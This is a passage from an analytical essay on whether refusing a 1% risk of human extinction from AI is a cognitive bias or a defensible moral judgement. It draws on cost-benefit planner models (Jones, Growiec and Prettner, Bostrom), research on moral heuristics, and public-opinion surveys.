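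On average, participants divided the money too evenly. They rightly favoured projects where money would achieve more, but paid too little attention to which disasters people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices and found that participants gave the effect of the money about four-fifths of the weight that the best solutions required, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter.

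Some of the evenness may come from averaging. If half of the participants spent everything on one project and half spent everything on another, the average would look like an equal split. As Elga and colleagues acknowledge, splitting money evenly is also a sensible habit in ordinary life, where the first million dollars usually achieves more than the last. In the experiment, however, participants knew that every dollar spent on a project would work equally well.

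Different wording didn't help. In two further versions, Elga and colleagues described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen, and in one of them they also told participants by what factor the budget could raise that chance. People divided the money much as before, and more of them failed a comprehension check. The researchers recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one by one.

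How much this matters depends on how large the risks are. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, but few people think humanity faces several threats that are each likely to destroy it. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest for small risks. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 90% and 99%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point does only 10% more good than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. When every risk is that small, an organisation can fund the project that removes the most risk per dollar. Participants were fairly good at identifying that project, but they tended to spread the money instead of giving it all to that one.

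## What extinction risk would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

The participants in Elga and colleagues' study only had to reduce the risk of extinction. They never had to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for something else, which is the choice that powerful AI may present. Economists approach this choice by imagining a planner who wants the best for everyone and compares total welfare in a world with AI and a world without it. Dev, who would not risk human survival for any benefit, would object to calculating total welfare, because it puts survival on the same scale as income.

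### The planner's rule

Welfare here means everyone's well-being added up over time. The planner assigns each person a number for each year, called utility, which depends on how much the person consumes and is zero if the person is dead. She usually also discounts the future, counting a year of life for less the further away it is.

Let W₀ be welfare without AI, W₁ welfare if AI goes well, and d the one-off probability that AI kills everyone. Extinction leaves no welfare at all, so AI is worth the risk when

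(1 − d) × W₁ ≥ W₀.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. If AI would raise welfare by a quarter, she accepts a risk of up to 20%. She refuses a 1% risk only if AI would raise welfare by about 1% or less.

This is the earlier expected-value rule for the Australian bargain, with W₁ − W₀ as the benefit B and W₀ as the harm C.

To put numbers into the rule, the planner has to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Economists start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. Hardly anyone would agree to certain death for that sum, so the planner needs some way to estimate how people value large risks from how they value small ones.

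She does this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. With a coefficient of 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3 an eighth.

### An illustration

In this example, present consumption is 1, a year of life at that level is worth 6 units (u(1) = 6), and a small increase from there is worth the amount of the increase (u′(1) = 1). AI would make everyone ten times richer, immediately and permanently, and consumption would otherwise stay at 1.

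With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the highest acceptable risk is

d = ln 10 / (6 + ln 10) ≈ 28%.

With a coefficient of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Tenfold consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.9, which justifies a risk of 0.9/6.9, or 13%. Utility never exceeds 7, so no increase in consumption justifies a risk of more than 1/7. The table extends the example.

| Coefficient | Ten times richer | 100 times richer | Unlimited wealth |
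|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 28% | 43% | Any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

A person with a coefficient of 2 would accept a 10% risk of extinction to become ten times richer, but no amount of money would persuade her to accept a 15% risk. If a pollster asked her only about the 15% risk, her refusal could be mistaken for a protected value.

### Growth and longer lives

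*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) applies this calculation to American figures. Jones valued a life at about $10 million and assumed that a 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so a year of life is worth $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption of $40,000, which is where the 6 in the illustration comes from.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. A year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the planner switches the AI off once the ratio reaches ten. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer after running a total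 extinction risk of about one in three. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

If the risk is 2% a year, running the AI for a year does as much harm as losing 12% of consumption and raises consumption by only 10%, so the planner never switches it on. A planner with logarithmic utility can therefore go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none when the estimated annual risk rises from 1% to 2%. Jones describes both estimates as "completely made up", and nobody has a reliable way to determine which is more accurate.

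His second model, like the planner's rule above, has a one-off risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept, depending on what AI provides.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
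| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The limits for unlimited wealth are lower than in the illustration because people would have become richer anyway, so AI adds less.

When the coefficient is 2 or 3, longer lives justify much more extinction risk than greater wealth does. Jones explains that gains in life expectancy are in the same units as extinction risk and don't lose their value as people get richer. His planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2% a year, including 1 percentage point for mortality. At that rate, an endless stream of years adds up to 50. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67 years, which by itself justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

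Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones lowered the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the limit for unlimited wealth with a coefficient of 3 fell from 2.6% to 0.9%, because there was more to lose. But if lives also doubled in length, the same change raised the limit from 27% to 91%. The second result depends partly on his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, he found that doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

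Expecting humanity to die out from some other cause has the same effect as discounting the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models both individual mortality and extinction risk, and argues that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. In Jones's formula, a 1% annual chance of extinction from other causes would raise the 2.6% limit to 3.3%.

### A much stricter answer

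*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is named after the informal term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. It models a planner who compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% a year under an AI that has taken over the main economic and political decisions. In the simplest version of the model, this AI either serves human interests or kills everyone at once.

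At a discount rate of 3%, the planner tolerates an extinction risk of 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. Growiec and Prettner also considered an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only at a later date. With a coefficient of 1.5, the planner accepts this AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger instead keeps growing as people get richer, she never accepts the AI.

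With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the limit is 4.9% in Jones's model and 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's, so risk aversion can't fully explain the difference. Most of it comes from the value of a year of life in each model. Jones calculated this from the value of a statistical life, whereas Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and measure present consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000, so if people now consume $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year.

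At that multiple, with a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. People so far above subsistence already have nearly all the utility consumption can give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from a gamble. If present consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same formula would put the limit at about 9% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% limit is therefore poor evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out almost any risk of extinction.

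Growiec and Prettner also asked how much the planner would pay to make AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. She would also accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without AI, so a planner can accept a risk and still be willing to pay a lot to reduce it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reached a smaller figure by the more familiar method of valuing lives in dollars. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk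 of roughly 0.3%.

### Waiting for safer AI

The highest limits come from a calculation that deliberately leaves out future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because without a medical breakthrough everyone will die anyway.

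The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If d is the probability that building it causes human extinction, then building it raises life expectancy when (1 − d) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

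This calculation treats the 1,400th year of life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, though his simplest rule values the gamble the same as declining it. In later versions, he gives extra years less value the longer a person lives, which lowers the acceptable risk, but not dramatically.

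He also lets the planner wait while researchers make AI safer. In each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If the risk from AI is already 1%, a year of research can remove at most one percentage point, so waiting that long isn't worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and of more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

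By this calculation, the 80% of Australians who supported a 10-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% were mistaken. If we assume, to fit Bostrom's model, that the catastrophe would kill everyone, going ahead at once gives people 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years of life on average. Waiting gives them about 1,094, because 22% die of other causes during the ten years. The delay would be worthwhile only if AI added less than about ten years to life expectancy.

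A planner who cares about humanity as a whole loses much less by waiting, since people who die in the meantime have descendants. She loses mainly by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

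*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. An error in the code affected its results on when to pause. With the error corrected, pausing is sometimes the best choice in the model.

Bostrom doesn't think his calculations support any particular policy. He points out that a badly run pause might push AI development into military programmes or less careful countries.

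### Refusing 1% without a protected value

Half of Australians refused the bargain they were offered when it carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's simplest rule would allow a 33% risk of everyone dying, even if the 20 extra years of life were the only benefit.

Had the survey offered only wealth, a planner could have refused on fairly ordinary assumptions. In Jones's model, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of 2.6% when the coefficient is 3. Three changes would each bring this down to about 1%:

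- raising the coefficient to 4.5;
- valuing a year of life at 16 times annual consumption instead of six;
- lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.6%.

But in the same model, much longer life would justify some risk of extinction, however little the planner cares about extra wealth. Adding just two years to life expectancy justifies a 1% risk.

Someone with 40 years left would need different assumptions to turn down the Australian offer. This again assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and, for simplicity, ignores the benefit to the climate. She might refuse because she doubts the benefits, as Ben did, but she would have to put the chance of gaining the extra 20 years below 2%. Impatience is a less likely explanation, because she would have to discount the future by about 80% a year, so that next year mattered less than half as much as this one.

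She might also think that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel differently and that their view could lower the limits. Our planner would have to count extinction as about 50 times worse than the loss of everyone's remaining years to refuse the bargain on these grounds.

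Counting future generations could easily account for a factor of 50. Schubert and colleagues quoted an estimate of 10 quadrillion future lives. An extra 20 years for each of the eight billion people alive today comes to 160 billion years, or two billion lives of 80 years. A planner who gave every future life full weight would accept this benefit only if the extinction risk were below about one in five million, and her survey answers would be hard to distinguish from Dev's.

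Her refusal depends on the benefit going only to people alive today. If every later generation also lived longer, and only because of the gamble, the benefit would grow along with the loss, as in Jones's example where doubling the length of life justifies a 50% risk. But if people would eventually find the same cures without taking the risk, the gamble only brings the cures forward, and most future people gain nothing from it.

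### Who gains, and who decides

All of these limits assume that everyone shares in the benefits. In the illustration with a coefficient of 2, making everyone ten times richer justified a risk of 13%. If only one person in ten became ten times richer and the rest gained nothing, the limit would be 1.5%, and if only one in 20 did, it would be 0.7%. Many people may expect the owners of AI companies to take most of the gains, and could refuse a 1% risk for that reason alone.

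Even if everyone gained equally, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption, while the average person values it at six times his. She would run an AI that offers 10% growth at a 2% annual risk of extinction, but the average person would not. Bostrom likewise expects old and sick people to want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people.

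In reality, no planner adds up these interests. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. These people seem unusually willing to take existential risks, and competition may make them feel forced to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race between two rivals. Each rival counts only its own loss from a disaster that would harm both, whereas a planner would count both losses. In the model, a rival that worries more about the other's safety standards has a stronger incentive to hurry.

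The planner's rule also doesn't consider whether people have consented to the risk, so it leaves out Carla's objection. The models also omit much of what people might lose even if AI went well. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a goal defined only by consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after AGI. In the illustration with a coefficient of 2, becoming ten times richer adds 0.9 units to a life worth 6. If people also lost 0.85 units because they no longer had useful work or control over their lives, the planner would refuse a 1% risk.

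## Is the refusal a bias?

A planner who weighs costs and benefits can refuse a 1% risk of extinction, but she needs a reason, such as concern for future generations. Most people who refuse in surveys probably haven't weighed costs and benefits this way. They may just have felt that the offer was wrong, and several researchers think such feelings cause mistakes about vaccines, pollution and car safety. If the same is true of human survival, perhaps governments shouldn't give these refusals much weight.

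### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief deserves less trust because of how people came to hold it. For example, a woman who learns that her thermometer always reads 20 degrees should stop relying on it. A debunking argument against the refusal to risk human survival could go as follows:

1. People refuse because they rely on certain mental shortcuts.
2. These shortcuts respond to features that don't matter morally, such as whether a risk is exactly zero.
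3. A moral judgement deserves little weight if it comes from a process that responds to such features.
4. So these refusals deserve little weight.

The argument shows at most that people's feeling that a trade-off is wrong is poor evidence that it is wrong. It doesn't show that they are wrong to refuse the trade-off.

Experiments can test the first premise, though most existing experiments are about things like wheat and vaccines. The second premise is a claim about what matters morally, so experiments cannot establish it.

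### Moral heuristics

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "moral heuristics" for simple moral rules that usually work well but sometimes lead to errors. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he argues that these heuristics are widespread, and that we can recognise the errors without first agreeing on a contentious moral theory.

One of Sunstein's examples is a car company that will spend at most $10 million to save a life, and so leaves out a safety feature that would cost $100 million and save only four. People tend to punish such a company more harshly than one that imposed a risk without doing the calculation. Sunstein thinks they are following the rule "do not knowingly cause a human death", which serves them well in daily life. But a government that builds a highway also knows that some drivers will die on it, and few people conclude that highways are wrong.

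To call this an error, Sunstein needs a standard of correctness. He proposes that a law's consequences matter to whether it is good, other things being equal, and he hopes that even people who believe strongly in rights will agree. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, objects that this principle is too weak to show that anyone has made a mistake. Someone can agree that consequences matter and still think that the rule against knowingly causing death matters more. Sunstein would need the stronger claim that good consequences often outweigh such rules, and many people reject that claim.

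The first premise of the debunking argument is also open to doubt. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) points out that people maintain moral rules deliberately, even if the rules began as automatic emotional reactions. Dev, who would never risk human survival for any benefit, may have first felt horror and then decided on reflection that the feeling was right. Most of the refusals in Baron and Leshner's studies also remained after a deliberate search for exceptions.

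Some of Sunstein's readers thought he should have gone further. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) argued that understanding heuristics undermines the common objection that utilitarianism clashes with our moral intuitions. If the intuitions come from unreliable shortcuts, the clash is no reason to give up the theory. But utilitarians also start from moral convictions, such as the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and a sceptic can ask where those came from.

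Sunstein is especially suspicious of intuitions about exotic cases, because people have no experience of them to learn from. Few cases are more exotic than a trade involving human survival. This is a reason to distrust the intuitions of the Australians who refused the 1% bargain, but those who accepted it had no more experience. The people who accepted may also have relied on a shortcut, since Schubert and colleagues found that people tend to overlook the future generations that extinction would prevent.

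### When governments act on protected values

Baron is mainly concerned with what happens when such judgements guide public policy. Governments often have to compare things that have no market price. For example, they may have to decide whether yearly mammograms for women under 50 are worth the expense and the extra X-rays. One way to make such comparisons is to ask citizens how much they would pay for each benefit.

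*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviewed evidence that survey answers often hardly depend on the size of the benefit. In one survey, people would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. In another, they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

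Suppose people would pay up to $100 for the weaker device and up to $120 for the stronger one. A government that followed these answers would buy the weaker device at $96 and reject the stronger one at $132. It would then pay $24 per unit of safety, even though the stronger device offered safety at $11 per unit.

Protected values create a further difficulty because they give the government no trade-off rate. If one citizen says that a forest must never be cut down and another says that a town must never lose its jobs, there may be no policy that satisfies both. An official who took "never" literally about human survival would have to spend any sum to cut the risk of extinction from one in a billion to one in two billion, even if that left nothing for hospitals. Baron suspects that people protect values partly because they don't separate consequences from the actions that produce them.

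This is a strong argument against building absolute values into a cost-benefit calculation, but a weaker argument that the people who hold them are mistaken. Baron calls an answer biased if it ignores something it ought to reflect "given the purposes of measurement". By this definition, a woman who says her vote is not for sale has given a biased answer to an economist who wants to know its price, but she hasn't made a moral error.

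### Is 1% a small risk?

Zero-risk bias arises because people put a special value on getting rid of a risk altogether.

Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, asked people to choose between a large cut in one small risk and equal, smaller cuts in two. Both options reduced the total risk by the same amount. When the researchers described the cuts as improvements on the present situation, people preferred to cut both risks, unless they could eliminate one. When the researchers compared the remaining risks with an ideal of no risk, more people were indifferent between the options, as one would expect if they cared only about total risk.

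In other experiments, people evaluated single reductions in risk and again placed a particularly high value on reaching zero. They valued eliminating a risk less if its source would remain. This suggests that people want to get rid of the danger itself so that they no longer have to think about it.

Sunstein describes a related mistake he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how terrible it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. In the car safety survey, tripling the reduction in risk raised its value by only a fifth. If fear of extinction rose as slowly with probability, people would find a 1% risk only about twice as bad as a 1-in-10,000 risk, although it is a hundred times as likely.

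Someone could refuse a 1% risk without making either mistake. If every flight had a 1% chance of crashing, an airport with 1,000 departures a day would see about ten crashes a day. Nobody would call it probability neglect if a passenger stayed at home, and extinction would be far worse than a plane crash. Australians' support for a 10-year delay also doesn't look like zero-risk bias, because the delay would have left a 0.5% risk of catastrophe.

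Giving too much weight to small risks, a subtler distortion, could still affect some answers. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles, people give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that these weights are too high for unlikely outcomes. Suppose someone treats a 1% risk as if it were 4%. She will refuse the Australian bargain if she thinks the disaster is more than 24 times as bad as the benefits are good, although the true odds justify refusing only if she thinks it is more than 99 times as bad. Her refusal is therefore a mistake by her own standards if she thinks the disaster is 50 times as bad, but if she thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, she would still refuse after correcting the weight.

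Zero-risk bias is a more serious problem for people who refuse at any odds, because a world without AI would still have other risks. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026. AI accounted for about three percentage points of this, which leaves about two for everything else. Dev would have to turn down an AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, even if it would remove all of that 2% risk. He would keep the risk from AI at zero but accept a total risk 20 million times as high as the one he turned down.

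Some people choose this way about their own safety. In an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, participants chose between two cars. In a serious crash, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds preferred the first car. They understood the numbers, because they chose a 1.01% risk over a 2% risk when the airbag did not cause any of the deaths.

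Sunstein considers this an error, since a safety device should only have to make people safer overall. Koehler and Gershoff are less sure, because an airbag that kills drivers also damages trust in car makers and safety agencies, and so does more harm than the deaths alone. This defence is hard to extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to lose trust.

### The deaths that AI might prevent

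If AI would cure diseases, refusing it means some people who could have lived will die. The charge of omission bias is that people who refuse overlook these deaths because nobody would have caused them.

The Australian bargain makes the charge of bias look strong. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk that everyone dies reduces life expectancy by 0.4 years, or about five months, while the bargain offers nearly 20 extra years. Refusing it resembles refusing a vaccine that kills far fewer children than the flu does.

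Baron and Ritov call such choices biased because they prevent people from achieving their goals concerning outcomes. They don't claim that these people break their own rules, since many stand by the distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions even after thinking about it. But a person may also have the goal of not killing anyone, and she achieves it by refusing. Calling her refusal a bias assumes that causing a death and allowing one are morally equal, and she denies that they are.

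The law often supports her. Baron and Ritov note that courts have held drug companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine. Many countries have had no law against failing to rescue someone. Baron and Ritov think the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it sometimes makes no sense in such cases. Sunstein suspects that people generalise from ordinary life, where a murderer is usually more malicious than a bystander and more certain to cause a death. He thinks the distinction should disappear when the motives and results are the same.

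We can make some progress without settling this dispute by asking how much worse harm from acting would have to be to justify a refusal. Let w be the number of times worse it is, and p the risk of extinction. Someone with 40 years left, who is offered 20 more, should accept when

(1 − p) × 20 > w × p × 40.

The table shows the highest risk this allows.

| Harm from acting compared with harm from not acting | Highest acceptable risk |
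|---|---|
| Equally bad | 33% |
| Twice as bad | 20% |
| 10 times as bad | 4.8% |
| 50 times as bad | 1% |
| Harm from not acting counts for nothing | 0% |

In the flu experiment, the reluctant participants accepted a vaccine with about half the death rate of the disease, as if a death from the vaccine were twice as bad. The same weighting would lower the limit only to 20%. So omission bias of the usual size can't explain why someone refuses a 1% risk. She probably has a different reason, such as concern for future generations or doubt about the benefits.

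Baron and Ritov suggest that participants who accepted no risk from the vaccine may have compared the vaccine deaths with a world where all the children were alive, and ignored the deaths from flu. Refusing any risk to human survival, however small, would require the same absolute rule. Someone who thinks causing harm is much worse than allowing it, but still cares about people who die of disease, should accept the bargain if the odds of extinction are low enough.

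It also isn't obvious that refusing AI counts as doing nothing. A survey respondent can leave the world as it is by declining an offer, but companies are already building more powerful AI, and voters who object have to support a ban or a pause. Baron and Ritov report an earlier experiment in which people who were told that keeping the status quo would require action tended to favour giving it up. In AI policy, omission bias could lead people to let development continue.

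### Fearing AI and using it

Another charge is that people who refuse to risk extinction don't live by their answer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and in March 2026, 27% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had never used AI tools. If these polls are accurate, at least a quarter of Americans have used AI and think it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

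Someone can want governments to stop a dangerous technology and still use the existing version without contradicting themselves, if one person's use makes no difference to the danger. Similarly, a driver can support a petrol tax and still drive to work, because one person staying home would not slow climate change.

However, small shares of a large risk can add up. Suppose a billion people use AI and the money they bring in raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each user's average share is then one in 100 billion. With eight billion lives at risk, that is 0.08 expected deaths per user, or one for every 12 or 13 users. The defence works only if losing a single customer would reduce the risk by much less than this average. That may well be true, because a company with a billion users is unlikely to change its plans when one of them leaves.

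Using AI is harder to reconcile with a strict protected value. People who believe that nobody should take part in a gamble with human survival might be expected to avoid AI companies, just as people with a protected value for forests tend to avoid shares in logging companies. Most people evidently don't avoid AI companies, either because few of them hold that belief or because they see no connection between using a chatbot and human extinction.

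The charge is more damaging when it concerns other risks to humanity. International flights can speed up the spread of a new disease, and there must be some tiny chance that one of them helps start a pandemic that nobody survives. Anyone who refuses to raise the probability of extinction at all, whatever the benefit, would have to oppose air travel and probably most of modern life. People who refuse only substantial risks, such as 1%, can fly without contradicting themselves.

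### Do people mean the numbers?

Critics can also doubt whether the survey answers express a considered judgement. The answers have no consequences for respondents, and those who refused the Australian bargain did not actually give up 20 years of life. Economists call statements like this cheap talk. Jain found that few voters who expect extinction rank AI among their main concerns, which suggests that some of them don't mean what they say.

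Answers may also express political loyalties. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%, even though both groups had seen the same advances in AI.

Real decisions can go wrong in similar ways to hypothetical ones. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* that people's hypothetical choices about insurance violated basic laws of probability, and evidence from insurance markets suggested that customers make the same mistakes with their own money. So an irrational answer to a hypothetical question may still reflect what someone would really do.

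Many people also have trouble with numbers. According to *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008), almost half of Americans have difficulty with tasks such as using a calculator to find the difference between a regular price and a sale price. They may not clearly understand how a 1% risk differs from a 0.1% risk.

The clearest evidence comes from a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of the population would have answered exactly zero.

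These three averages can differ so much because some people gave very high numbers. If five people answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, the most common answer would be 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%. A headline saying that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would misrepresent most of them.

In a poll less than two months earlier, the same organisation had offered verbal answers instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In the later poll, half of Americans put the chance at 15% or more. If opinions had not changed and the questions were otherwise comparable, at least 16% of Americans would have described a risk of 15% or more as "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not understand what the different probabilities imply.

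The 15% is also hard to reconcile with Coleman and colleagues' later finding that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, since extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The two studies had different samples, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

Newer polls of the general public mostly ask people to answer in words, rather than percentages, when rating how likely or worrying extinction is. The newest percentage estimates come from smaller or more specialised groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table compares their estimates with others.

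| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 (Growiec and Prettner) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
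| Harvard audience, March 2026, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded | Median about 50% |
| The same audience, after the talk | The same | Median 70% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But the increase after a single event suggests that even interested people are not firmly committed to their estimates. The groups also estimated different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people who talk about "doom" don't all mean literal extinction.

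These doubts make it uncertain how many people would really refuse a 1% risk, but they don't show that refusing is a mistake, because they also apply to people who accept. A respondent who ticks "yes" to 20 more years of life isn't risking anything either. Fear of AI also isn't mainly due to ignorance, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Americans who know more about AI are more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it.

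### Refusing any risk and refusing 1%

The debunking argument works best against people who say they would refuse at any probability above zero. Zero-risk bias plausibly explains their answer, and they would keep the risk from AI at zero even if this left humanity in much greater danger from something else. They are also open to the charge of inconsistency, because they accept tiny risks of extinction whenever they support air travel. They can answer the charge of omission bias only with an absolute rule against causing harm, since a rule with any finite weight would be outweighed at low enough odds. Many of them may not mean "never" literally, as Baron and Leshner found when the chance of harm from the wheat was one in ten million.

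Much less of the argument applies to refusing a 1% risk. Overweighting small probabilities could explain some of these refusals, but only among people who would otherwise have been fairly close to accepting. People who gave no weight to the deaths AI might prevent could be accused of omission bias, but even they would be mistaken only if causing a death is no worse than allowing one. People who refuse a 1% risk can use AI and travel by plane without being inconsistent. Doubts about surveys are a reason to be careful with the claim that half of Australians would refuse, but not a reason for those who would refuse to change their minds.

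## Could the refusal be a sound moral judgement?

Even if no mental shortcut explains why someone turns down a 1% risk of human extinction, her judgement could be wrong, so we need to know whether she has a good reason for it. Carla, Ben and Dev all refused for reasons that aren't in the planner's calculation. Philosophers, legal scholars and psychologists have developed arguments that each of the three could use to defend their refusal.

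### Gambling with other people's lives

Carla objected to the Australian bargain because nobody had asked the people who would bear the risk. She could argue as follows:

1. A gamble with human survival puts everyone's life at stake.
2. Nobody may put other people's lives at stake without their consent.
3. Billions of people have not consented, and young children and future generations can't.
4. So nobody is entitled to take the gamble.

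Her conclusion is about who may decide, not whether the gamble is a good one. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help and the patient's reason for refusing is silly. Similarly, the half of Australians who turned down a 1% risk of catastrophe were withholding their consent, whether or not zero-risk bias influenced them. The debunking argument is about people's reasons, so it does little to weaken this defence.

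In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018) explains why a cost-benefit calculation leaves out Carla's complaint. If the aim is to maximise total welfare, it does not matter who gains and who loses, so one person's gain can make up for another's death. He thinks good arguments support two stricter standards in American law. Roughly, one requires an activity to be safe, and the other requires its risks to be as low as feasible. A factory owner could not meet either standard just by showing that he gains more than his neighbours lose.

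But Carla's second premise, that it is always wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent, would forbid most of modern life. Airliners occasionally crash onto people who never chose to fly, and no government could get everyone's consent to a dam or a motorway.

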